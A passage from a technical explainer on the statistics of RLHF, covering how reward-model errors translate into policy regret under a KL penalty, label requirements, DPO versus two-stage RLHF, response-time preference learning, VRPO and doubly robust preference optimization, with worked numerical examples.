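The mean error cancels, as it should, since a constant error does no harm. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and β is 0.5, the regret is about 0.01. Halving the errors reduces the regret to about 0.0025.

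A similar formula holds for errors of any size. The policies proportional to π* · exp(uδ/β) form a path from the best policy at u = 0 to the learned policy at u = 1. The regret is exactly V/(2β), where V is the average variance of δ along this path, weighted by 2u so that policies closer to the learned one count more. The small-error approximation uses only the variance at u = 0.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, point out that earlier analyses did not show this reduction in regret because they applied the split from the unpenalized case to the penalized objective and bounded the two error terms separately. The two terms nearly cancel when the errors are small, because the penalty keeps π̂ close to π*. Zhao and colleagues instead bound the regret by an average of δ²/β under a policy between π̂ and π*. Their bound is second-order,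 but it is at least twice the small-error value.

### Curvature instead of orthogonality

An orthogonal loss can also make the effect of reward error second-order, but the penalized plug-in loss, L(π, r̂) = −E_π[r̂] + β · KL(π, π_ref), isn't orthogonal. If the policy's probabilities change by a small amount h(y), with the changes summing to zero, and the reward changes by δ(y), the mixed derivative is −Σ h(y)δ(y). This is zero for every h only if δ is the same for every response.

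The learned policy does in fact move in proportion to the error:

π̂(y) − π*(y) ≈ π*(y) · (δ(y) − μ)/β.

At β = 1, a response that the reward model overrates by 0.1 more than average becomes about 10 percent more likely. Curvature keeps the resulting drop in the objective small, as it did for the strongly convex losses in the previous section. Close to π*, the drop β · KL(π̂, π*) is approximately (β/2) · Σ(π̂ − π*)²/π*, and substituting the shift above again gives Var(δ)/(2β). Orthogonality would instead make the shift itself smaller.

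A developer could therefore benefit from both. Suppose again that no reward error exceeds ε. The error's variance under any policy is then at most ε², so the path formula limits the penalized regret to ε²/(2β) for any ε. Suppose also that an orthogonal correction reduces the effective error from ε to ε², up to a constant. Substituting ε² for ε in the same bounds gives the right-hand column.

| | Plug-in | Orthogonal |
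|---|---|---|
| No curvature (no KL penalty) | 2ε | 2ε² |
| Curvature (KL penalty β) | ε²/(2β) | ε⁴/(2β) |

The powers of ε are the same as in the previous section, where the right-hand column came from Foster and Syrgkanis's theorems, but the bounds now also show the effect of β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the plug-in bound from 0.2 to 0.05 and the orthogonal bound from 0.02 to 0.0005. At β = 0.01, the penalized plug-in bound rises to 0.5, which exceeds the simple limit of 2ε = 0.2. That limit still applies with a penalty, so curvature improves the plug-in guarantee only when ε is below 4β. Stronger optimization means a smaller β, so a correction becomes more valuable as the developer optimizes harder.

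### When one error is large

At β = 1, the best policy in the three-response example gives C a probability of 0.0007. The reward model overrates C by 6 and scores the other two responses correctly, so the variance of δ under the best policy is 0.027 and the small-error formula gives a regret of 0.013. The actual regret is about 1.12. Of this, 0.62 is lost true reward and about 0.49 is extra KL penalty, because the learned policy moves further from the reference than the best policy does.

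The next table keeps everything else fixed and varies the error on C.

| Error on C, at β = 1 | Regret predicted by Var(δ)/(2β) | Actual regret | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too high | 0.00009 | 0.00013 | 1.4 |
| 1 too high | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 2.0 |
| 2 too high | 0.0015 | 0.0062 | 4.2 |
| 4 too high | 0.006 | 0.12 | 20 |
| 6 too high | 0.013 | 1.12 | 84 |
| 6 too low | 0.013 | 0.0007 | 0.05 |

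The formula is already off by a factor of two when the error equals β. It also treats overrating and underrating alike, although underrating C by 6 does almost no harm.

The failure comes from computing the variance under the best policy, which almost never writes C, so C hardly affects the result. Along the path from the best policy to the learned policy, the probability of C rises to 0.23 and the variance of δ rises from 0.027 to 6.4. The weighted average of the variance along this path is about 2.2, and half of that is the true regret.

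A developer can't compute the path average without knowing the true reward. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, replace it with a bound based on the labelled data:

regret ≤ (coverage factor) · Var_data(δ)/(2β).

The coverage factor is the largest importance ratio for any response under any policy on the path. In the example, with data from the reference policy, it is about 23, because the learned policy raises the probability of C from 0.01 to 0.23. The variance of δ on that data is 0.36, so the bound is about 4.1. The bound is nearly four times the true regret, but it shows a danger that the small-error formula does not show.

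Dandapanthula and colleagues also construct a case in which an AI judge has low error on the data but the policy trained on it has high regret. The judge correctly scores good outputs at 0 but gives bad outputs a positive score, although their true reward is −1. The starting model rarely produces bad outputs, so the judge looks accurate on its samples. Suppose bad outputs have a probability of 0.001 and the judge scores them at 1. Its mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is only 0.004. But at β = 0.1, the trained policy produces a bad output about 96 percent of the time, and its regret is 1.6. The small-error formula predicts a regret of less than a millionth, because the best policy almost never produces bad outputs.

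*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise concludes, from experiments with different proxy reward models, that accuracy alone may not predict overoptimization.

The distribution of the errors matters as well as their average size. If δ is normally distributed under the best policy, the formula Var(δ)/(2β) is exact at every β. If the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, so that huge overratings are rare but not exponentially rare, E_π*[exp(δ/β)] can be infinite and the formula no longer applies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach arbitrarily high scores without being any better than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. The paper's measurements of actual reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors. This is reassuring about the most extreme failure, but light tails don't guarantee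 a small regret at a given β, as the three-response example shows, where the error never exceeds 6 and so has no heavy tail.

Liu's proof guarantees that regret is second-order in the reward error only if every error is below β/2. The regret is then at most 3/(4β) times the variance of the error under the learned policy. At β = 0.05, the limit on each error is 0.025. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.025 between two rewards changes the win probability from 50 percent to 50.6 percent. Measuring a single pair's win rate with a standard error as small as that change takes about 6,400 comparisons. A reward model can share information across many pairs, but the condition is still hard to meet because it applies to every response the policy might give.

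### How many labels the penalty saves

The mean squared error of a well-specified reward model typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. A first-order regret then shrinks like 1/√n, so reaching a target regret τ takes on the order of 1/τ² labels. A second-order regret shrinks like 1/(βn), so reaching the same target takes on the order of 1/(βτ) labels. At β = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, ignoring constants, this is a million labels for the first-order regret and 10,000 for the second-order regret.

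Zhao and colleagues proved this faster rate, usually written O(1/ε) with ε as the target regret, for both numerical ratings and preference pairs. Their method collects labels in two batches. The first comes from the reference policy and must be large enough to bring every reward error below β, so its size grows like 1/β² and depends on coverage. The second comes from a policy trained on the first batch and contains on the order of 1/(βτ) labels.

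They also proved that on the hardest problems, when β is below 1/4 and τ is below 1/256, any method needs at least on the order of the smaller of 1/(βτ) and 1/τ² labels, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the reward model. The faster rate is therefore the best possible when τ is small. For preference pairs, the number of labels their method needs also grows like e^B, where B is the largest possible reward, because when one response wins almost every comparison, it is hard to tell how much better it is.

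*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contrasts the 1/τ rate with the older lower bound of 1/τ² for learning without a penalty. Its method does not account for uncertainty in the estimated rewards. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* that the method's regret bound contains the factor e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is also the most by which optimization can multiply a response's probability. So even with the fast rate in n, the guarantee can require an enormous amount of data.

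Ji and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by lowering each estimated reward according to its uncertainty. They assume a fixed dataset and finite sets of prompts and responses. M is the number of prompts times the number of responses per prompt times a coverage coefficient. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable worst-case regret is M/(βn) when β is above roughly √(M/n), and √(M/n) when β is smaller. With 100 prompts, 10 responses per prompt and a coverage coefficient of 10, M is 10,000, so a dataset of a million labels gives the faster M/(βn) rate only for β above about 0.1. A language model has far too many possible responses for these numbers to apply directly, but the condition shows that weaker penalties need more data before curvature improves the rate.

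Liu found the same two regimes in tasks with many steps, where the rewards are known but how actions change the state is uncertain. This uncertainty leads to errors in each action's estimated long-run value, which affect the policy as reward errors would. In simulations, the regret fell like 1/√n at first and like 1/n once n was large enough. Liu also derived the exact constant for large n, which is a variance divided by 2β, as in the formula above. With a million samples for each combination of state and action, the predicted regret matched the measured regret to within 2.1 percent on seven test problems.

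These fast rates all apply to the penalized objective. As with the entropy bonus in the previous section, regret on true reward alone can be larger, here by up to β · log A with A responses and a uniform reference policy. Keeping this extra loss below τ requires a β of about τ/log A, which is small enough to return the problem to the slow regime. Liu notes that the sample requirement is then 1/τ² again, as in learning without a penalty.

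At the other extreme, a very large β makes penalized regret small even without training, because the penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the untrained reference policy has a penalized regret of at most 1/(8β), which is 0.0125 at β = 10.

### Merging the stages

DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model, but the reward implied by that policy, β · log(π/π_ref), can still be wrong. The formulas above apply with δ as the implied reward minus the true one.

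In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches when one or both models are *misspecified*, meaning that no parameter setting gives the correct answer. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and measure the true penalized objective.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
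| Policy model can represent the best policy | Both find the best policy | DPO finds the best policy, and two-stage RLHF may not |
| Policy model cannot | Two-stage RLHF finds the best policy available to the model, and DPO may not | Either can do better |

DPO does better than two-stage RLHF when the reward model is too simple, because two-stage RLHF loses information in the first stage that it cannot recover. When the policy model is too simple, two-stage RLHF can still learn the correct reward and search for the best available policy. DPO picks the policy whose implied reward best fits the recorded preferences, which may not be the best one available. Even when new comparisons are collected during training, DPO doesn't always match two-stage RLHF in this case. If both models are misspecified but can express exactly the same rewards, two-stage RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well,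 and DPO with new comparisons can beat both.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines the problem for policies close to the reference. When a policy model has limited capacity, two-stage RLHF produces the same policy for many different rewards. DPO can express only one reward from each group that shares a policy. If the true reward is another one in the group, DPO can't fit it exactly and may produce a policy that corresponds to a different group. The paper proposes a change that moves DPO towards the RLHF solution.

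In a language model, the policy also has a harder task than the reward model, which only has to score a finished response. The policy has to choose each token, and the right probability for the first token depends on the rewards of all possible continuations and on how likely the reference policy is to generate them. Shi and colleagues suggest this is why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy.

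DPO can also need more data than reward modelling. Shi and colleagues study two-token responses whose reward depends on only k of d features of the first token. With n training examples, a reward model can use this sparsity to achieve a squared error that shrinks like k · log(d)/n. DPO has to combine the reward with the reference policy's behaviour, which can make all d features relevant, so its error shrinks no faster than d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and leaving out constants, DPO's error is about 14 times larger.

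That comparison relies on an estimator that searches for the best k features, which takes a lot of computation. The practical alternative guarantees only √(k · log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least about d², and when n is that large, the practical guarantee is weaker than d/n. So the theorem shows what reward learning can achieve in principle, but evidence that ordinary reward models are more efficient has to come from experiments.

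Shi and colleagues ran such experiments with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. As the theory predicts, two-stage RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO did better with the weak reward model. DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to a particularly poor reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 training comparisons, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implied reward as the data became scarcer. The models are small by current standards, but Shi and colleagues cite several larger studies with the same pattern, including one where two-stage RLHF beat DPO when it had a good reward model.

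## Can the reward model be fitted with a corrected loss?

The bounds in the previous section all shrink as the reward error does, so a developer can also reduce regret by fitting a better reward model. Two methods from 2025 use causal inference tools to do this. One learns from the time annotators take to decide, and the other uses a second, richer model of their preferences. Both now treat the reward as the target of estimation and some other quantity as the nuisance.

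### Why fast choices signal strong preferences

People usually decide quickly when one answer is much better and slowly when the two are close. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes this with the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use for choices between two options. Let X be a prompt with two responses, and let r(X) now stand for the difference between their rewards. After τ units of time, the annotator has gathered evidence equal to r(X)·τ + B(τ), where B(τ) is random noise with mean zero and variance τ. The annotator picks the first response (Y = 1) if the evidence reaches +1 before −1, and the second (Y = −1) if it reaches −1 first. T is the time until the decision. A large reward difference moves the evidence to one of these barriers quickly.

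At the moment of decision the evidence equals Y, so Y = r(X)·T + B(T). The noise still averages zero at that moment, because the annotator stops without knowing what the noise will do next. Averaging over many decisions about the same pair gives

E[Y|X] = r(X)·E[T|X].

The reward difference is therefore the average choice divided by the average response time. The model also implies that P(Y = 1|X) = σ(2r(X)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that r is half the reward difference used in the first section. The average of Y is tanh(r) = 2σ(2r) − 1, so the average response time is tanh(r)/r.

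If r rises from 3 to 4, the better response's win rate rises only from 99.75 to 99.97 percent, and a developer would need a couple of thousand comparisons to notice the change. But the average response time falls by a quarter.

### Making the loss orthogonal

The identity suggests fitting r by least squares with the plain loss

E[(Y − r(X)·t(X))²],

where t(X) is a fitted model of the average response time and serves as the nuisance. Let r* and t* be the true values. For a given X, this loss is smallest at r = r*·t*/t, so if t is 10 percent too high, the fitted reward difference is 9 percent too small. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses a preliminary reward estimate r₀, which the developer can fit to the choices alone:

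E[(Y − (T − t(X))·r₀(X) − r(X)·t(X))²].

The difference T − t is the part of the response time that the timing model did not predict. If t is too high, T − t is negative on average, and the correction raises Y by roughly the excess in r·t.

To check that this loss is orthogonal, change r by a small amount h(X). Apart from a factor of −2, the derivative of the loss is

E[h·t·(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)].

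Now change each nuisance in turn, starting from the true values.

- Changing r₀ by u(X) adds −E[h·u·t*·(T − t*)]. This is zero because T averages t* for each X.
- Changing t by s(X) affects the factor in front of the bracket, which adds E[h·s·(Y − T·r*)]. This is zero because of the identity E[Y|X] = r*·E[T|X].
- The same change in t also affects the terms inside the bracket, which adds E[h·t*·s·(r₀ − r)]. This is zero because r₀ and r both equal r* at the true values.

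In the plain loss, the term inside the bracket is −E[h·t*·s·r*] instead, which is generally not zero.

If the reward model is flexible enough to fit each X separately, the remaining error has an exact formula:

r − r* = (r₀ − r*)(1 − t*/t).

This product has the same form as the doubly robust bias in the treatment example. If r* is 2, r₀ is 1.6 and t is 10 percent too high, the plain loss gives 1.82 and the orthogonal loss gives 1.96.

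Sawarni and colleagues also allow the developer to skip the timing model and set t = tanh(r₀)/r₀. The loss remains orthogonal, but an inaccurate r₀ then makes both factors wrong.

The orthogonal loss is quadratic in r, so Foster and Syrgkanis's theorem for strongly convex losses applies. Sawarni and colleagues use it to derive a bound in which a nuisance error of ε adds as little as order ε⁴ to the squared error of the fitted reward.

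### How much the response times help

For rewards that are linear in known features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance grows exponentially with the size of the rewards in a choice-only fit but only linearly in the orthogonal fit. The next table applies their formulas to repeated labels of a single pair. It gives the variance for one label; with n labels, the variance is divided by n.

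| Reward difference r | Win rate of the better response | Average response time | Variance from choices alone | Variance with response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.38 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 14.2 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 101 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 746 | 4.00 |

A developer who uses choices alone needs about 34 times as many labels for the same accuracy at r = 3, but only about 18 percent more at r = 0.5. Response times therefore help most on pairs where annotators mostly agree, and much less where they often disagree.

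These variances also assume a large dataset. The preliminary estimate r₀ comes from choices alone, and its error can grow like e^S/√n, where S is the largest reward difference. Orthogonality makes the effect of this error second-order, but it can still matter when rewards are large and data is limited.

Sawarni and colleagues simulated the choices and response times in all their experiments. In one, they used a random neural network to generate the true rewards and trained each model on 2,000 comparisons. They also varied the height of the barriers, with higher barriers representing more cautious annotators, who wait for more evidence. Regret here is the reward lost by using the fitted model to pick between two new responses.

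| | Choices alone | Plain loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, barrier 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Squared error, barrier 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Regret, barrier 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Regret, barrier 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

At the higher barrier, the orthogonal loss reduces squared error by 23 percent compared with the plain loss, but reduces regret by less than 3 percent. Most of the reduction in regret comes from using response times at all. Picking the better of two responses depends only on the sign of r, so estimating its size more accurately often doesn't change the choice. A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size, so it could benefit more from the orthogonal loss, but the experiments didn't train one.

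They also used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, and treated an existing preference model as the true reward. The orthogonal loss again had the lowest error and regret.

### Response times from real annotators

A recorded time includes a delay for reading the responses, which the developer must subtract to get T. Sawarni and colleagues state that an error in this delay has only a second-order effect, but they treat it as an error in t alone, and a wrong delay also changes every T. If T and t are both too long by d, the shift cancels in T − t, and the loss returns r*·t*/(t* + d), which has a first-order error in d. With r* = 2 and d = 0.05, the result is 1.81. For text, the delay also varies with the length of the responses, so it would distort some comparisons more than others.

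*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested real response times with a method that needs weaker assumptions. The method ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward differences. Ranking by response time worked poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of text preferences from 227 crowdworkers. The annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength. When comparisons were ranked by how far four annotators agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Information about preference strength can therefore improve a reward model, but response times in this dataset were a poor source of it.

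Annotators also differ in their preferences. Suppose 30 percent of them strongly prefer answer A (r = 2) and 70 percent slightly prefer answer B (r = −0.5). The average reward difference is 0.25 in favour of A, but A wins only 48 percent of comparisons, so a model fitted to choices alone gives B the higher reward. The orthogonal loss leads to the same error because it divides the average choice by the average time, which assumes one reward function for everyone.

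Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead weight each choice by a function of its own response time. They prove that this recovers the average preference if all annotators share a barrier, even if its height is unknown. They tested the method on 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The estimated preferences had a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of about 0.998 with the average of the individual fits, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for estimates from choices alone. The improvement is small, and the decisions were simple. They note that the standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

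### Variance-reduced preference optimization

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which needs no new kind of label. It addresses the concern that the reward model is too simple. For example, Bradley-Terry rewards cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A richer model can represent them, but training a policy on it is harder. VRPO therefore keeps the simple model and uses the richer one, called the auxiliary model, only to help fit the simple one.

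Let D be a prompt with two responses, and let Z be 1 if the annotator prefers the second response and 0 otherwise. The simple model has parameters θ and loss ℓ(D, Z; θ), such as the Bradley-Terry loss. The auxiliary model, which the developer trains first, estimates the probability q(D) that Z = 1. The loss it predicts for a pair is

G(D; θ) = q(D)·ℓ(D, 1; θ) + (1 − q(D))·ℓ(D, 0; θ).

VRPO then minimizes the average over the labelled pairs of

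ℓ(D, Z; θ) − G(D; θ) + E[G(D′; θ)],

where D′ is a fresh pair of responses to the same prompt from the sampling policy, here also the reference policy. Fresh pairs need no human labels, so the developer can generate as many as the computing budget allows. Because D and D′ come from the same policy, G(D; θ) and G(D′; θ) have the same average. The added terms therefore have mean zero for every θ, however bad the auxiliary model is.

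### Less variance, the same bias

Suppose the longer response adds a helpful example in half of the pairs, and annotators prefer it 90 percent of the time. In the other half it adds only padding, and they prefer it 50 percent of the time. The simple model's only input is length, so it must give every pair the same probability, and the best value is 0.7. With the usual loss, its estimate is the share of labels that favour the longer response. That share depends partly on how many pairs with a helpful example happened to be in the sample, and VRPO removes this dependence.

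| Method | Average estimate | Variance, multiplied by n |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| VRPO with a correct auxiliary model | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| VRPO with an auxiliary model that swaps 90% and 50% | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| VRPO with a correct auxiliary model, but 75% of fresh pairs are helpful | 0.8 | 0.17 |

A bad auxiliary model doesn't change the average, but it can raise the variance above that of the usual loss. A wrong sampling policy shifts the average even if the auxiliary model is correct. Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO is doubly robust, meaning that either a correct sampling policy or a correct auxiliary model is enough, but only if the simple model can represent the true preferences. If it can't, the simple model's best fit depends on which pairs it is fitted to.

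However, VRPO has no first-order advantage if the simple model is correct. The model's expected gradient is then zero for every pair, so the choice of pairs adds no variance for VRPO to remove. VRPO reduces variance only when the simple model is wrong, and even then it converges to the same wrong answer as the usual loss. In the example, VRPO estimates 0.7 more precisely, but 0.7 is wrong for both types of pair.

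Ye and colleagues likewise split the bound on expected regret into a part due to the simple model's limitations, which VRPO leaves unchanged, and a part due to variance, which VRPO reduces. Their main theorem also assumes that the θ that best fits the preferences gives the best policy available to the model. They call this assumption restrictive, and Shi and colleagues' results on DPO show how it can fail. Without it, Ye and colleagues show only that VRPO has a smaller bound on regret.

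### VRPO in experiments

Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly in its one-stage form, which applies the corrected loss to DPO or a variant of it. In the first experiment, the models completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The average reward was about 0.95 when the sampling policy and the auxiliary model were both correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one was correct, and below 0.8 when both were wrong.

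On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, they approximated the sampling policy with a model fine-tuned on the dataset's own responses. The AI judge GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's replies to those of ordinary DPO in 78 to 81 percent of comparisons, and to those of Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, in 53 to 64 percent. On the more general prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, VRPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 93.8 percent of the time, and Dr. DPO beat it 90.9 percent. Adjusting for reply length reduced the gap to less than one percentage point. VRPO's gains were smaller on a summarization dataset, where the available sampling policy was not the one that had written the responses.

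The two-stage version is closer to ordinary RLHF. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on the VRPO reward model won 58 to 64 percent of comparisons against one trained on the usual reward model when both policies sampled their replies at random. It won 48 percent when both always chose the most likely token. With another reinforcement-learning algorithm, the win rate ranged from 52 to 77 percent.

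Lower variance may not explain these gains. The theory averages G over unlimited fresh pairs, but Ye and colleagues describe sampling a pair for each prompt. If they drew only one fresh pair per labelled pair, that pair's randomness would add 0.04 to the variance in the example and bring it back to 0.21, the same as for the usual loss. The gains might then come from something else, such as training on the auxiliary model's predictions.

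The judge also makes mistakes. When asked how fast a hummingbird moves its wings, the policy trained on the VRPO reward model credited "sorel muscles", which do not exist. The judge preferred this reply for explaining the bird's adaptations, though the competing reply also had errors.

### From a better reward to a better policy

Both methods reduce the average error on the labelled pairs, but a policy can still move to responses that those pairs rarely include.

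In the three-response example, B is 3 points better than C on the Bradley-Terry scale, which corresponds to r = 1.5 here. Of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, only about 10 compare B with C. If the reward model had to learn their difference from those 10 pairs, the standard error would be roughly 1.5 points with choices alone and 0.8 with ideal response times. At β = 0.5, overrating C by one standard error would multiply its weight by about 20 with choices alone and by 5 with response times. Response times would therefore help a lot, but C would still be much too likely. VRPO's fresh pairs come from the same policy, so they contain C just as rarely. VRPO also doesn't correct the error if C is overrated because the reward model is too simple.

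Neither method changes the second stage, which is still a plug-in step. To make the policy less sensitive to the remaining errors, the developer has to correct the policy's own training objective.

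## Can the policy objective be made doubly robust?

A developer can evaluate a policy much as the doubly robust score evaluated the hospital's treatment. The developer combines a model's predictions for the policy's responses with a correction from the labelled responses, and can then train the policy on the corrected value. If the developer knows which model wrote the labelled responses, only one of the two nuisances has to be estimated, because the other is the probability that model assigns to each response, which the developer can calculate.

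### Texts with a single rating

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) covers the simplest case, in which the data are single texts instead of pairs, each with a number that records a reader's response, such as a rating. These numbers can mislead if readers choose what they read. People who use hate speech are more likely to open hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on their ratings may learn that such posts please readers in general. Many crowdsourcing projects avoid this problem by assigning texts to readers at random, which makes the dataset a randomized trial.

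The target is the average rating that random readers would give to the trained model's texts. The basic method, causal preference optimization, multiplies each recorded rating by the text's importance ratio and maximizes the average. The doubly robust version instead weights the difference between each rating and an outcome model's prediction, then adds the average prediction for a large set of generated texts. A fixed language model writes these texts, and another importance ratio adjusts for how it differs from the trained model, so the developer doesn't have to generate new texts after every update.

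Lin and colleagues prove that if the assignment probabilities are known, the estimate is unbiased for any outcome model, even one fitted to confounded ratings. It also has lower variance than weighting alone if the generated texts far outnumber the rated ones and the outcome model predicts reasonably well.

Taken literally, the overlap condition can't hold for a language model. If a platform draws from a fixed collection of 10,000 texts, each has a probability of 1/10,000 and every other text has zero, so the trained model could never write anything new. The experiments instead used probabilities from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the collection. This gives new texts some probability, but the probabilities are estimates, so the guarantee for known probabilities no longer applies exactly.

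One experiment trained Llama 2 to write less hateful comments, and another trained it to write texts that increase readers' support for Hong Kong's 2019–2020 protests. GPT-4 judged the results on 2,000 prompts per task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.22 and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.17, both low.

For hate speech, the doubly robust version beat training on the outcome model alone, but its lead over weighting alone was not quite statistically significant. For Hong Kong, weighting alone did better. The outcome there was hard to predict, and the outcome model may have added more noise than it removed.

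In a harsher test, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every rating used to fit the outcome model and kept the original ratings for the correction. Training on the outcome model alone then gave significantly worse results. The doubly robust version did slightly better than it had with the undamaged outcome model. The theory doesn't predict this improvement, and they don't explain it.

### From ratings to pairs

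RLHF data usually record which of two responses won. Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapts the score to such pairs. Its target is the probability that a response from the trained policy beats a response from the reference policy:

p(π) = E[g(Y, Y′)], with Y from π and Y′ from π_ref.

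Here g(y, y′) is the probability that annotators prefer y to y′, and the notation omits the prompt. This target does not require the Bradley-Terry model, so g can contain cycles. The preference model ĝ, which estimates g, may be a Bradley-Terry reward model or something more flexible.

Xu and colleagues assume that the reference policy also generated the labelled responses. Let π_s(y) be the probability of response y under this sampling policy, π̂_s(y) the developer's estimate of that probability, and w(y) = π(y)/π̂_s(y) the importance ratio. For a labelled pair Y₁ and Y₂, let Z be 1 if the annotator preferred Y₁ and 0 otherwise.

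The *direct estimate* draws new responses Y from the policy and uses the preference model to compare them with both labelled responses. It averages

½[ĝ(Y, Y₁) + ĝ(Y, Y₂)].

This is the plug-in approach, and any bias in the preference model carries over to it.

The *importance-ratio estimate* uses no preference model. It averages

½[w(Y₁)·Z + w(Y₂)·(1 − Z)],

which is half the importance ratio of whichever response won. If the policy is the same as the sampling policy, every ratio is 1 and the estimate is 0.5, as it should be for a policy playing against itself. A policy that writes winning responses more often gets a higher estimate.

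DRPO adds a correction to the direct estimate:

½[w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)]·[Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)].

The second bracket is the preference model's prediction error on the labelled pair, and the first determines how much that error matters for this policy. If the policy favours both responses equally relative to the sampling policy, the error has no effect. If it strongly favours a response that loses more often than predicted, the correction lowers the policy's estimated win probability.

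### The correction on three responses

In the three-response example from the first section, the reward model gives the rare, bad response C a reward of 4 instead of −2, and at β = 1 the trained policy produces C 23 percent of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the trained policy's true probability of beating the reference policy is 0.45, but the direct estimate is 0.64. A developer relying on that estimate would think training had improved the policy when it had made the policy worse.

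Suppose one labelled pair contains A and C, and the annotator prefers A. The reward model predicted a 1.8 percent chance that A would win, so the prediction error is 0.982. The importance ratios are 0.42 for A and 23 for C. The correction for this pair is therefore ½ × (0.42 − 23) × 0.982, or about −11. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, this correction lowers the average by 0.011. About 20 of the 1,000 pairs contain C, and their corrections lower the estimate from 0.64 to 0.45 on average.

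The next table shows the average estimates for this policy when the preference model, the assumed sampling policy or both are wrong.

| Preference model | Assumed probabilities of A, B and C | Direct estimate | Importance-ratio estimate | DRPO estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 (correct) | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Overrates C | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 (correct) | 0.644 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
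| Correct | 0.40, 0.59, 0.01 | 0.450 | 0.411 | 0.450 |
| Overrates C | 0.40, 0.59, 0.01 | 0.644 | 0.411 | 0.449 |
| Overrates C | 0.495, 0.485, 0.02 | 0.644 | 0.444 | 0.550 |

In the fourth row, DRPO is almost exactly right even though both models are wrong, because they are wrong about different responses. The preference model is wrong about C, and the assumed sampling policy is wrong about A and B. In the last row, both are wrong about C, and DRPO removes only about half of the error. Weighting alone does better there because C rarely wins and so contributes little to the weighted estimate.

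### Why the bias is a product of two errors

Swapping Y₁ and Y₂ doesn't change the correction, provided that ĝ(y, y′) and ĝ(y′, y) add up to 1. Its average is therefore the same as the average of w(Y₁)·[g(Y₁, Y₂) − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)]. Drawing Y₁ from the sampling policy and weighting it by π/π̂_s is equivalent to drawing it from π and weighting it by π_s/π̂_s. Adding the direct estimate and subtracting the true value leaves

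bias = E[(ĝ(Y, Y′) − g(Y, Y′))·(1 − π_s(Y)/π̂_s(Y))],

with Y from the policy and Y′ from the sampling policy. This has the same form as the bias in the hospital example. Xu and colleagues bound it by a constant times the product of two root-mean-square errors, those of ĝ and of the ratio π̂_s/π_s. The constant depends on the largest importance ratio.

The formula holds for every policy π with finite importance ratios, so DRPO's objective has the universal orthogonality that Foster and Syrgkanis require for losses without curvature. This means the correction stays valid as the policy changes during training. As in the hospital example, the correction requires cross-fitting or a preference model fitted on separate data.

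### What remains when the sampling policy is known

If the developer generated the labelled responses with a known model and kept its exact probabilities, π_s/π̂_s is 1 everywhere, so the bias is zero no matter how inaccurate the preference model is. The probabilities must match the actual sampling procedure, including its temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are). Most observational studies lack this guarantee because nobody knows exactly how, for example, doctors chose whom to treat.

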